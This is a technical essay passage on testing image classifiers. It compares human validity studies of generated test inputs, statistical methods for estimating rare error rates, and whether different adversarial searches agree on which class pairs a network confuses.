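*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an image as valid if a person can confidently assign it to one of the task's classes. A picture of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still label it as an animal. Label preservation is stricter, because people must assign the image to the same class as the seed.

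### How confusing are the images to people?

Kang and colleagues ran a large human study to test whether SINVAD searches among realistic images. They reasoned that a search over pixels can change a classifier's answer by adding noise that people ignore, while a search confined to realistic images has to find an ambiguous image to do so.

For each of 100 MNIST digits, SINVAD looked for a similar image with a different predicted class. The classifier's two highest-scoring classes for that image became the pair for the seed. Two pixel-level attacks, FGSM and C&W, then started from the same digit and aimed for the same boundary. Together with the original digits, this made 400 images. Kang and colleagues made another 400 from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. About 300 people per collection each looked at 33 images and rated from 1 to 5 how much each one resembled the source class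 and how much it resembled the target class. The two ratings give a confusion score:

$$\text{confusion score} = 5 - |\text{target rating} - \text{source rating}|.$$

A clear 7, rated 5 as a "7" and 1 as a "9", scores 1. An image rated 3 for both scores 5.

SINVAD's image was the most confusing of the four that shared a seed in 55% of the MNIST comparisons and 58% of the EMNIST ones, compared with 25% expected by chance. The typical difference was modest. On MNIST, a randomly chosen SINVAD score is higher than a randomly chosen FGSM score about 63% of the time, counting ties as half.

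An image of static would also get a confusion score of 5, because people would rate it 1 for both classes. Kang and colleagues therefore added the two ratings. The average total was 6.12 for SINVAD's digits and 6.24 for real ones, so most of SINVAD's images can't have been images of static. But the total doesn't distinguish clear images from ambiguous ones, since 5 + 1 and 3 + 3 are both 6.

These results support the claim that SINVAD's images are realistic, but suggest that many of its successes aren't clear errors. If people hesitate between a 7 and a 9, it's hard to call the classifier wrong for answering "9". The pixel attacks produced less confusing images, and these are probably better examples of errors, because a noisy but obvious 7 has a right answer. Kang and colleagues report ratings of resemblance, not how many images people would still assign to the source class, so we can't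 tell from their study what share of the successes were errors.

### How often does the image keep its label?

Weißl and colleagues asked people more directly. For each of five image collections, about 20 people looked at ten images from each tool and selected every class they recognised, if any. On MNIST, people recognised at least one digit in 79% of cases for SINVAD and 97% for Mimicry. The table splits the answers by class. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction, assuming that each answer names one class. Weißl and colleagues make the same assumption when they add the source and target shares.

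| Images | Tool | Source class | Target class | Another class | No class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SINVAD | 36% | 27% | 16% | 21% |
| MNIST | Mimicry | 46% | 42% | 8% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 26% | 12% | 21% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 47% | 9% | 24% | 20% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 24% | 6% | 40% | 29% |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 19% | 6% | 46% | 29% |

Even on MNIST, people recognised the source class in only about a third of SINVAD's images. Mimicry's 46% isn't an error rate either, because some of those images may lie on the source side of the boundary, where the classifier is right.

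On ImageNet, Mimicry's label preservation drops to 19%, below SINVAD's 24%. Weißl and colleagues explain that SINVAD mostly blurs the original photograph, which leaves enough detail for people to identify it, while Mimicry mixes features of two classes into objects that may be unfamiliar. The raters may also have had trouble telling the classes apart, since the ten ImageNet classes include three sharks and two rays, and many people couldn't tell an electric ray from a stingray even in an untouched photograph. The published table has no ratings of untouched photographs for comparison.

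Ten images per tool is a very small sample. If the raters mostly agreed, the 95% interval for SINVAD's 36% on MNIST would be about ±30 percentage points, so the gap between 36% and 46% could easily be due to chance.

Riccio and Tonella used more images, but from fewer classes. They ran SINVAD and four other tools on seeds that all showed the digit 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella set aside the images on which the two disagreed about validity. For SINVAD, their percentages work out to roughly these counts:

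| Images | Generated | Raters agreed | Valid | Kept the source label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 96 | 96 | 56 |
| House numbers | 100 | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| ImageNet | 20 | 10 | 6 | 5 |

If the seed's label still applied to an image, the classifier had misclassified it. For house numbers, the label still applied to only 6 in 100 images. Most of the others looked like real house numbers but showed a different digit. One had started as a 5, but people read it as a 1. Riccio and Tonella report a much higher label preservation of 83% for ImageNet, but only six of the 20 images were valid, and five of those kept their label.

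None of these images came from the experiment that measured class escape rates. Kang et al. and Weißl et al. searched for boundaries without a fixed target, and Riccio and Tonella describe a version of SINVAD that changes one latent number at a time, guided by the classifier's scores. A search with a fixed target can't stop at the nearest class. It probably has to change the seed more when the target is a very different digit, so I expect label preservation to be lower for those pairs.

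If label preservation differs between pairs, accounting for it could change their order. The pairs 4 to 9 and 4 to 7 have similar success counts (940 and 921), but the classifier made seven test errors on the first and none on the second. Suppose people still saw a 4 in half of the images labelled "9" but in only a tenth of those labelled "7". The searches would then have found about 470 errors for the first pair and 92 for the second, and most of the disagreement with the confusion matrix would disappear. These shares are invented, but the real ones could be measured. Three people could each judge 30 successful images for each of the 90 pairs, making 8,100 judgements. This would take about 16 hours in total at 7.2 seconds per judgement, the average time for a SINVAD digit in the study by Kang and colleagues. The share for each pair would still be uncertain by up to 18 percentage points.

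### Can software do the checking?

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a variational autoencoder (VAE) to check automatically whether test images were valid. A VAE reconstructs images poorly when they are unlike its training data, so they rejected any image whose reconstruction scored below a threshold. By this standard, an average of 42% of the tests from three existing tools that change pixels directly were invalid.

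People often accept images that a validator rejects. Riccio and Tonella tried the same kind of validator on MNIST images from DLFuzz, one of the three tools, and it accepted only 37% of them. Human raters accepted every image on which they agreed. A slightly grey background is enough to make a digit unlike those in MNIST, but people can still read it. The 42% is therefore a poor estimate of how many images people would reject.

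The validator has the opposite weakness with SINVAD's images. It accepted all 20 ImageNet images, although people agreed on ten of them and rejected four of those. The validator checks whether an image resembles the training data in its small details, and images from a generative model tend to. It also ignores the label, so it accepts a 4 that has become a perfect 9.

Changing the generator can help more than filtering its output. Merabishvili and colleagues pulled a StyleGAN's latent codes toward their average, which makes images more typical but less varied. On MNIST, people accepted 11 of 25 final images without this step and 20 of 25 at the best setting. On CIFAR-10, the number accepted rose from 13 to 17.

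HyNeA, the diffusion-based method, preserves the label even more often. Weissl and colleagues showed people each tool's ImageNet images and asked whether the source class was present. On average, it was judged present in 79% of images from HyNeA, 29% from Mimicry and 46% from GIFTbench, another diffusion-based tool. Raters were unsure about 2.5% of HyNeA's images and 7.5% of the others. HyNeA also reached its chosen target class every time on ImageNet, so a targeted search can produce mostly real errors. Its loss function penalises pixel changes, which probably helps preserve the label.

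### Would the error occur in use?

An image can keep its label and still be irrelevant in practice. DLFuzz preserved the label in 99% of its valid MNIST images, a higher share than any other tool that Riccio and Tonella tested, but it did so by adding faint noise that a camera or scanner would be unlikely to produce. A confusion matrix avoids this problem if the test images come from the same source as the images the classifier receives in use, because each kind of image then appears about as often in the test as it does in practice.

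Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that tests based on the worst possible input are too strict, because most real inputs don't come from an adversary. They propose calling a network robust if it meets the requirement with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ over the inputs it will receive. For a class pair, the corresponding quantity is the probability that the classifier assigns a random image of the source class to the target class. The targeted error rate estimates this probability by counting these errors.

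Measuring a rare error rate this way takes far more images than finding a single error. If the true rate is $P$ and the tester draws $N$ images, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of $P$, is $\sqrt{(1-P)/(NP)}$. To estimate a rate of 0.1% with a standard error one tenth as large, a tester needs about 100,000 images of the source class.

Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing more of the inputs that are likely to cause errors, then correcting for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in use and $q(x)$ the probability that the search draws it. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, give the standard estimate, which in the notation of class pairs is

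$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ is an error}\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

The indicator is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Therefore, if the search draws an error 500 times as often as it occurs in use, that error counts for only $1/500$.

Here is an invented example, in which people write 4s in three styles and a search draws 1,000 of them:

| Style of 4 | Share in use | Share in the search | Weight | Drawn | Read as "9" |
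|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open top | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 200 | 0 |
| Closed top | 4.9% | 30% | 0.163 | 300 | 6 |
| Closed top, curved stem | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 400 |

The classifier misread 406 of the 1,000 images, or 41%. The weighted estimate is $(6 \times 0.163 + 400 \times 0.002)/1{,}000$, or about 0.18%. The six errors on ordinary closed-top 4s contribute more to this estimate than the 400 errors on the rarest style, so a tester looking only at the raw count would probably try to fix the wrong problem. The weighted estimate is also much more precise than a plain count, which would need about 11,000 randomly chosen 4s to match it.

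The correction works only if the search can draw every kind of input that causes an error. If this search had never produced an ordinary closed-top 4, the estimate would have been 0.08%, less than half the true rate, with no sign of the problem in the data. Kruse and colleagues warn that a search can miss less likely failures in this way when failures occur in several separate regions.

### Why escape rates can't simply be reweighted

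To turn a class escape rate into an error probability, a tester would need a human label for each image, its probability in use, and the probability of the search drawing it. The tester could use the roughly normal distribution of the latent codes as a proxy for the probability in use. The probability of the search drawing an image has a simple formula for SINVAD's first generation, but not after the genetic algorithm has repeatedly selected and recombined the candidates.

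Even the first generation would give useless weights. If the seeds' codes follow a standard normal distribution, each latent number has a variance of 1 among the seeds and 2 after SINVAD adds its starting noise. With $d$ latent numbers, the weight of a code $z$ is

$$\frac{p(z)}{q(z)} = 2^{d/2}\,e^{-|z|^2/4}.$$

For a typical candidate, $|z|^2$ is about $2d$, so with $d = 400$ the weight is about $10^{-27}$. Because the average weight has to be 1, nearly the whole estimate depends on candidates too rare for any search to draw. In practice the estimate would be almost exactly zero for every class pair.

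With ten latent numbers instead of 400, a typical weight would be about 0.2, which is manageable. Kang and colleagues found that VAEs of about this size still reconstruct most MNIST digits well enough for the classifier to recognise them. However, small VAEs did worse on unusual digits, which matter most for estimating errors, and the smallest ones redrew an odd-looking 7 as a 3, a 4 or a 9.

Much recent work tries to choose a better $q$. Kruse and colleagues use a normalizing flow, a generative model that runs in both directions, which lets them calculate the probability of any input. They draw samples in the latent space, fit a new search distribution to the samples closest to failure, and repeat. They tested this method on a simulated robot, a racing car and a fighter jet, each described by 3 to 12 numbers, far fewer than an image needs. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive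 importance sampling* (2026) reports that engineers who study rare failures increasingly use such flows.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes another approach, which uses a fast approximation of a slow simulator to choose where to sample. For image classifiers, asking people what an image shows takes longer than running the network. A model that predicts people's answers could therefore guide the sampling, as long as people still label the images used in the final estimate.

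### Reaching rare errors in stages

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, avoid importance sampling because it works poorly with many dimensions. They use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Let $s(x)$ be the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so that the classifier gives the target class once $s(x)$ reaches zero. For a series of rising levels $L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K$, with $L_0 = -\infty$ and $L_K = 0$,

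$$P(s(x) \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s(x) \ge L_k \mid s(x) \ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

Applied to 4s and the target "9", the method would work like this:

1. Draw 1,000 random 4s from a generative model and calculate $s$ for each.
2. Set the first level so that the best 10% of the images pass it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps. Accept a step more readily if it leads to a more probable image, and reject it if $s$ falls below the level.
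5. Repeat from step 2 until at least 10% of the images have $s \ge 0$, then multiply the shares together.

If three rounds each keep 10% and the classifier then labels 40% of the images "9", the estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.4$, or 0.04%. A plain sample of 1,000 images would contain such an image less than half the time. The result is a probability because step 4 keeps the images distributed as they would be in use, apart from the requirement to stay above the level. SINVAD's genetic algorithm moves toward the target and does not account for how common the resulting images are.

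*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also describes splitting as better suited to problems with many dimensions, and mentions its use on self-driving policies. Splitting needs a graded score, so it couldn't use SINVAD's flat fitness function. If errors are impossible, splitting would run forever, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the estimated probability of error falls below a chosen minimum.

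For image classifiers, Webb and colleagues model the inputs as a single image plus random noise, which gives the probability that noise of a given size changes the classifier's answer. Estimating the probability that a classifier mistakes one class for another requires a model of how images of the source class vary in use. SINVAD's VAE doesn't provide this, because its latent space covers all ten digits and, as Kang and colleagues point out, a user can't choose which digit it generates. In a search for images misclassified as 9s, splitting in that space would soon fill the sample with real 9s. A conditional VAE would be a better starting point because it can generate images of a chosen digit.

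People would still have to check the final images. If one in a thousand of the model's supposed 4s actually looks like a 9, those images alone would produce an apparent error rate of 0.1%, more than the 0.04% estimated in the example. If people saw a 4 in only 30% of the images that the classifier labelled "9", the estimate would fall to 0.012%.

The generative model also limits what the estimate can cover. For example, Kang and colleagues note that a VAE trained on a face collection with few people of a certain ethnicity would rarely generate their faces. Both weighting and splitting would then underestimate how often errors on those faces occur in use, however many images the tester generated.

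## Do different searches pick out the same pairs?

Different kinds of search should agree about which class pairs are easy to confuse if their results depend mainly on the classifier, but will often disagree if the results depend on how each search changes an image. Most published tables of class pairs come from different classifiers as well as different searches, so small differences between the tables mean little, though some of the differences are large.

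### Adding ink to digits

Papernot and colleagues searched from every image in the MNIST test set toward each of the nine other digits, which made 90,000 attempts. The search works directly on pixels:

1. Calculate how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower the network's output for each class.
2. Find the two pixels that together do most to raise the target's output and lower the others.
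3. Set both pixels to full brightness.
4. Repeat until the network gives the target class or the search reaches its limit of 14.5% of the pixels.

The search succeeded 97% of the time and altered 32 pixels on average. In a smaller trial with no limit, it turned one example of each digit into each of the other nine, so all 90 class pairs were reachable.

On average, only about 30 of the roughly 1,000 attempts per pair failed, and the failures were not spread evenly. The digits 1 and 7 were hard targets, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy ones. The pattern was almost the reverse for source classes, with 0, 2 and 8 hard to start from and 1, 7 and 9 easy.

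A likely reason is that this search can only add ink. It can turn a 1 into an 8 by adding strokes, but turning an 8 into a 1 would require erasing most of the 8. The hard targets use little ink, and the hard sources use a lot. Only 9, which was easy both as a source and as a target, doesn't fit. Papernot and colleagues also tried a version that removes ink, which succeeded in 65% of 9,000 attempts, but they don't break down the results by digit. If the explanation is right, 1 and 7 should be easy targets for that version.

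SINVAD's decoder can remove strokes as well as add them. In SINVAD's results, 0 is the hardest target on average, and 7 is easier than most. The two networks also differ, so the search space may not explain the whole reversal. 1 was a hard target in both searches.

Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class scores during the searches. For the difficult pairs, the extra pixel changes mostly served to move the network's prediction away from the source class. After that, reaching the target took about the same number of changes for every pair. A pair's difficulty in this experiment therefore partly measures how confident the network was about the source digit, whatever the target.

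People correctly classified 90% of the altered digits in which the search had changed no more than about 14% of the pixels, compared with 95% of unaltered digits. Most of these successes were therefore real mistakes by the network, which is not true of SINVAD's. But scattered bright pixels are an unusual kind of damage, so the easy pairs in this table may not be the ones the network confuses in use.

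### What any search could achieve

If the size of the change is limited, researchers can calculate what any search could achieve. Zhang and Evans (2018) did this for MNIST in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, allowing each pixel's brightness to change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each image and each target class, they tried to prove that no such change could raise the target class's score above the source class's.

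The share of images without a proof is an upper bound on the success rate of every search that stays within the limit. It is also an upper bound on the targeted error rate for the same images, because leaving an image unchanged is also allowed. The method needs a network trained to make such proofs possible. For a network without this training, the bound was 100% for every pair.

Zhang and Evans found large differences between pairs and noted that they seem to follow visual similarity. The table compares the five pairs for which they give figures with the results of Kang and colleagues, who used a different network:

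| Class pair | Images without a proof | SINVAD successes in 1,000 | Test errors of SINVAD's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.26% | 557 | 0 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.92% | 788 | 0 |
| 6 to 5 | 3.55% | 803 | 2 |
| 9 to 4 | about 10% | 975 | 6 |
| 4 to 9 | 10.08% | 940 | 7 |

The three columns rank the pairs in nearly the same order. This is encouraging, but there are only five pairs, and Zhang and Evans chose them to illustrate low, medium and high vulnerability. The columns would agree more easily on such a selection than on 90 pairs, most of which have intermediate vulnerability.

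Their results for single digits also help to settle the disagreement between SINVAD and Papernot and colleagues over the digit 8. Their example of a highly vulnerable source is 8, with 22% of the 8s lacking a proof of robustness against at least one other digit, compared with under 4% of the 0s. This agrees with SINVAD, which succeeded most often when starting from 8, whereas Papernot and colleagues found 8 hard to start from. The digit 1 is again a hard target.

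### Weighting pairs by cost

Zhang and Evans wanted the proofs for a practical purpose. Some mistakes do far more harm than others, so they assign a cost $C_{st}$ to each class pair. If $u_{st}$ is the number of images of source class $s$ without a proof against target $t$, the average cost is

$$\text{robust cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s,t} C_{st}\,u_{st},$$

where $N$ is the number of images in the source classes that have any costly target. One of their examples is a forger who alters the digits on a cheque to make the amount larger. The cost of a change is the square of the difference between the digits, so 4 to 9 costs 25 and 1 to 9 costs 64.

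With the shares from the proofs, 4 to 9 contributes $25 \times 10.08\% = 2.5$ per image of a 4, and 1 to 9 contributes $64 \times 0.26\% = 0.17$ per image of a 1. The easier pair, 4 to 9, contributes about 15 times as much, even though each mistake has a smaller penalty. SINVAD's success rates reverse the order, giving 23.5 for 4 to 9 and 35.6 for 1 to 9. SINVAD also rates 4 to 9 as easier, but its rates are much closer together, so the larger penalty for 1 to 9 outweighs the difference. Weighting by penalty therefore requires rates with meaningful ratios, and two searches that rank the pairs in the same order can still lead to different priorities.

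Zhang and Evans then trained networks to reduce the cost. When they protected only 4 to 9, the number of 4s without a proof fell from 99 to 10 out of 982, and the network's ordinary error rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. Training can therefore make even a pair of similar-looking digits much harder to attack without reducing accuracy, and retraining may change a ranking of pairs.

### Cats and dogs

Several attacks on CIFAR-10 change very little of the image. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes a single pixel, but by any amount. It searches with differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm. Each of the 400 candidates consists of a position and a colour. The algorithm combines existing candidates to make new ones, and each new candidate replaces its parent if it gives the target class a higher score.

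On three networks, 17% to 23% of the targeted searches succeeded. Searches from cat to dog often worked, while searches from cat to automobile rarely did. This experiment used a distorted version of the test set and included images that the networks already misclassified, which may have made the search results agree more closely with the networks' ordinary errors. A second experiment used only correctly classified images from the original test set. Dogs and cats still stood out, although the overall success rate fell to between 3.6% and 6%.

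At such low rates, the second experiment's 2,700 targeted attempts on each network produced only about 96 to 162 successes, so the table of 90 pairs is sparse. SINVAD's classifier made 81 errors on the MNIST test set, so this search gave only slightly more information about pairs than an ordinary confusion matrix.

Su and colleagues describe their tables as roughly symmetric, meaning that a search from one class to another succeeds about as often as the reverse. SINVAD's results were often asymmetric. The two findings may be compatible, because the larger one-pixel experiment had only about 50 attempts per pair. With that few attempts and a success rate of 20%, chance alone could produce a gap of 16 percentage points between the two directions, which is close to SINVAD's average gap of 17.

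The symmetry also had clear exceptions. On one network, searches that started from ships succeeded much more often than searches that aimed for ships. Other networks had different exceptions, so the exceptions probably depend on the individual network and not on what ships look like.

### Why untargeted counts are different

In a follow-up, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018) allowed five pixels to change but did not set a target class. The search lowers the true class's score while keeping the change small. They counted which class each image ended up in and again found that every network they tried easily misclassified altered cat images as dogs.

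An untargeted search adds each image to only one cell, as a confusion matrix does, so its counts are not success rates for class pairs. Suppose a search could make the network label all of 100 cat images as dogs, and 90 of them as deer with a slightly larger change. Targeted searches would have success rates of 100% for dog and 90% for deer, but an untargeted search that always found the smallest change would report 100 dogs and no deer. A class that is always second nearest therefore looks unreachable.

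Su and colleagues call the counts an indirect map of the distances between classes, and suggest using it to plan attacks in two stages. On one network, airplanes were rarely changed to "truck", but airplanes were changed to "ship" and ships to "truck". They conclude that going through "ship" would be easier than aiming straight for "truck". That doesn't quite follow from the counts, because after the first stage the image is still a photograph of an airplane with a few altered pixels, and it may not be as easy to change to "truck" as a photograph of a ship.

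*One-Index Vector Quantization Based Adversarial Attack on Image Classification* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2024) attacks compressed images. The compression stores each small block of pixels as the number of a pattern in a shared list, and the attack changes one of these numbers. On three networks, the attack again easily turned cats into dogs and dogs into cats, but it rarely turned cats into cars. This attack also uses differential evolution on CIFAR-10, so the three studies are not fully independent.

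### Animals and vehicles

Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, used a very different attack and found a broader version of the same pattern. Their attack, PGD, takes 20 small steps, each in the direction that most helps change the classifier's answer. It can alter every pixel, but can change each colour value by only about 3% of its range. They applied it to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and to one whose training included attacked images (adversarial training).

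In the adversarially trained network, the attack often moved images from one animal class to another, but it almost never moved them from the four vehicle classes to the six animal classes. The ordinary network showed a weaker version of this pattern, probably because the attack succeeded so often that success rates had little room to differ between pairs. The two groups resemble the blocks of natural objects and artefacts that Alsallakh and colleagues found in ImageNet confusion matrices.

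The proofs of Zhang and Evans show a similar but smaller difference on CIFAR-10. About 20% of frogs had no proof against "bird", compared with 9% of cats against "airplane".

### Threes that become nines

Results from a recent latent-space search conflict with several of these patterns. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) uses a conditional GAN to fix the source class while an evolutionary algorithm varies the latent code. The search uses two fitness functions, neither of which has a target class. One rewards a low top score, and the other rewards a low score for the source class and a small gap between the two highest scores.

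With the second function, the digit 3 produced the most misclassified images, about 12% more than the digit 5. The classifier labelled most of these 3s as 9s:

| Classifier's answer for a generated 3 | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 63,784 | 59% |
| 5 | 36,660 | 34% |
| 8 | 4,916 | 5% |
| 2 | 3,039 | 3% |

The first function also led mostly to "9". With either function, more than 70% of the wrong answers that the classifier scored above 0.9 were "9".

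Starting from 3, SINVAD succeeded most often with 5 as the target (872 successes), while 9 was one of the harder targets (491). Its classifier also misclassified two test 3s as 5s and none as 9s. Both searches found 3 to 5 easily, but only Nesmachnow and Toutouh's often turned up 3 to 9. SINVAD also often succeeded when starting from 9, whereas Nesmachnow and Toutouh got only 1,698 misclassified 9s, about 1% of the images they generated for that digit.

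The large counts make these results look more certain than they are. Nesmachnow and Toutouh ran the search 30 times per digit for each function and counted every misclassified image it generated. Images from the same run descend from one another, so the counts could include thousands of near-copies of a single odd-looking 3. Counting one result per run would show how many independent searches ended at 9.

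On CIFAR-10, Nesmachnow and Toutouh's second function turned airplanes into cats 31% of the time, birds 25% and ships only 6%. Animal classes received 93% of the misclassified airplanes, whereas PGD almost never succeeded in that direction on the adversarially trained network. The classifiers differ, and PGD makes faint changes to a real photograph, while a GAN can redraw the whole airplane and its background. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify all the generated images correctly, but this function alone produced nearly three million successes, so nobody could have checked more than a small share.

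### Changing only the search, or only the classifier

Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, attacked a network that recognises 24 types of modulation, which are ways of encoding information in a radio wave. They ran three targeted attacks on the same network, which separates the effect of the search from that of the classifier. For each attack, they measured the share of each source class that the network assigned to the target class.

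PGD calculated a new disturbance for each signal. It worked especially well from the source class BPSK and toward the target class 16 PSK. Of the other two attacks, one used the same disturbance for every signal, and the other used one disturbance for all signals of a source class. Both were much less successful, and they pushed the network toward a few classes, mainly AM-DSB-SC, whichever class was the target. All three attacks were run on the same network, so these differences must come from the attacks. A tester who had used only a fixed disturbance might have concluded that the network confuses everything with AM-DSB-SC.

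Other studies keep the attack the same and change the classifier. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports success rates by target class for seven networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With "road" as the target, the attack succeeded 15% to 27% of the time on five convolutional networks, but 93% and 87% of the time on two transformers, a newer design. With "bicycle" as the target, it succeeded at least 85% of the time on all seven. The paper suggests that some classes depend on colours or coarse features that an attack can't easily imitate. That may explain the low rates for "road" on the convolutional networks, but it doesn't seem to explain the high rates on the transformers.

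*Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) adds cloud-like patterns to aerial images. One network tends to label the altered images "intersection" and another "sparse residential".

### The pairs that recur

The best-supported pairs are 4 with 9 and cat with dog. SINVAD's searches, the proofs of Zhang and Evans, and ordinary test errors all pick out 4 and 9, in both directions. The evidence for cat and dog comes from more networks, but the searches are more closely related to one another. People would also expect the two classes in each pair to look alike.

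Most of the results that don't recur concern a single source or target. For example, 0 is an easy target for a search that adds ink, and AM-DSB-SC is an easy target for a fixed radio disturbance. Such effects are common, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also finds that some targets require much larger changes than others. Before comparing two searches, a tester should remove the average effect of each source and target, as with SINVAD's table. Otherwise, two searches that only share an easy target could seem to agree about pairs.

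The tester could then take the top ten of the 90 digit pairs from each search and count how many appear in both lists. Unrelated rankings would share about one pair on average, and would share four or more only about 1% of the time. Both searches should run on the same classifier but change images in different ways, for example one through pixels and the other through a latent space. The tester should also compare each list with the classifier's test errors, because two searches can agree on a pair that the classifier rarely confuses in ordinary use. Sandler and colleagues print both an ordinary confusion matrix and the attack results for their network but don't calculate how well the two agree.

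## Can confusable pairs be found without a search?

A full table of SINVAD searches for the ten digits takes about 83 hours of computing and requires a generative model. A tester could first try to get more information from the test images. Besides the predicted class, the network calculates a score for every other class and the outputs of many internal units, and a tester can look for confusable pairs with several measures based on these numbers. These measures can take very little computing. Running the network once on each MNIST test image takes 10,000 classifier runs, fewer than the 15,000 that Weißl and colleagues allowed for a single search.

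### Averaging the scores

A soft confusion matrix averages the scores instead of counting the predictions. If $p_t(i)$ is the score that image $i$ gets for class $t$, the cell for source class $s$ and target class $t$ is

$$\text{soft}_{st} = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i \in s} p_t(i),$$

where the sum runs over the $n_s$ test images of the source class. Here is an invented example with four images of a 4:

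| Image | Score for "4" | Score for "9" | Score for "0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Third | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fourth | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The classifier is right all four times, so an ordinary confusion matrix has zeros in both the 4-to-9 and 4-to-0 cells. In the soft matrix, the 4-to-9 cell is almost nine times as large as the 4-to-0 cell.

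Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, use such a matrix to estimate how common each class is in a set of unlabelled images. The estimate combines the classifier's predictions on those images with how often it misreads each class, and can then be used to correct the predictions. On Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, the soft matrix led to higher accuracy than the ordinary one in all 12 settings, by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. This is indirect evidence that averaging scores measures a classifier's confusions more accurately when the counts are sparse.

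However, a soft cell isn't an estimate of the error rate. Sipka and colleagues show this with two classes of numbers, normally distributed around −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The best possible classifier gets 16% of each class wrong, but its soft cells settle at about 22% because examples it nearly got wrong count too. Adding more examples doesn't close this gap. An overconfident version that makes the same predictions has soft cells of about 18%. Soft cells from two networks can therefore differ just because one network is more confident.

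In *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights*, Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026) recommend the same matrix for models of how people choose between alternatives, in fields such as transport and health. They found that models with similar overall fit can have substantially different matrices.

On MNIST, the soft matrix may add little. Kang and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.996 between the top two scores, which leaves an average of at most 0.004 per image for all the other classes, or 40 points over 10,000 images. Each of the 81 misclassified images can add nearly a whole point, so the same few errors would probably dominate the soft matrix too, if the classifier that made them was equally confident. ImageNet-32 has an average gap of only 0.20, so there are far more near-misses to average.

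### Correlating the scores

The class-similarity measure that Alsallakh and colleagues proposed in 2020 is less affected by this problem. They use the raw scores, which are the numbers that a network calculates before it converts them into positive scores that add up to 1. If $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ are the raw scores for two classes, the similarity is their correlation over all images:

$$\rho_{st} = \frac{E[Z_sZ_t]-E[Z_s]\,E[Z_t]}{\sqrt{E[Z_s^2]-E[Z_s]^2}\,\sqrt{E[Z_t^2]-E[Z_t]^2}},$$

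where $E$ stands for the average. Suppose four images get these raw scores:

| Image shows | Raw score for "4" | Raw score for "9" | Raw score for "0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −3 |
| 9 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 0 | −3 | −4 | 9 |
| 1 | −4 | −1 | −4 |

The raw scores for "4" and "9" rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.87, while the correlation between "4" and "0" is −0.42. Converting the scores to probabilities nearly erases the differences among very small scores. Raw scores preserve these differences, which should help with a network as confident as one trained on MNIST.

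The formula doesn't use the true classes, so a tester can apply it to unlabelled images collected while the network is in use. It is also symmetric, so it can't distinguish 4 to 9 from 9 to 4.

Alsallakh and colleagues calculated these correlations for a network that recognises 2,622 celebrities, which took a few minutes on an ordinary processor. Celebrities who usually wear glasses formed a group of similar classes that didn't appear in the confusion matrix. The researchers then collected photographs of the same people without glasses from outside the dataset. On these photographs, the scores for the right person dropped significantly, and the network often got the person wrong. Similarities between classes can therefore lead to errors that don't occur on the original images.

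### Comparing active neurons

DeepInspect, a tool that Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019) present in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, looks inside the network. It groups the test images by predicted class and calculates how often each neuron, or internal unit, is active for each group. A neuron counts as active if its output is above 0.5. Let $P(j \mid s)$ be the share of images in group $s$ that activate neuron $j$. The distance between two classes is

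$$\Delta(s,t) = \sqrt{\sum_j \big(P(j \mid s)-P(j \mid t)\big)^2}.$$

For example, suppose three neurons are active for 90%, 20% and 70% of the 4s, for 80%, 30% and 70% of the 9s, and for 10%, 90% and 40% of the 0s. The distance is 0.14 between 4 and 9, and 1.10 between 4 and 0. By default, DeepInspect flags pairs whose distance is more than one standard deviation below the average.

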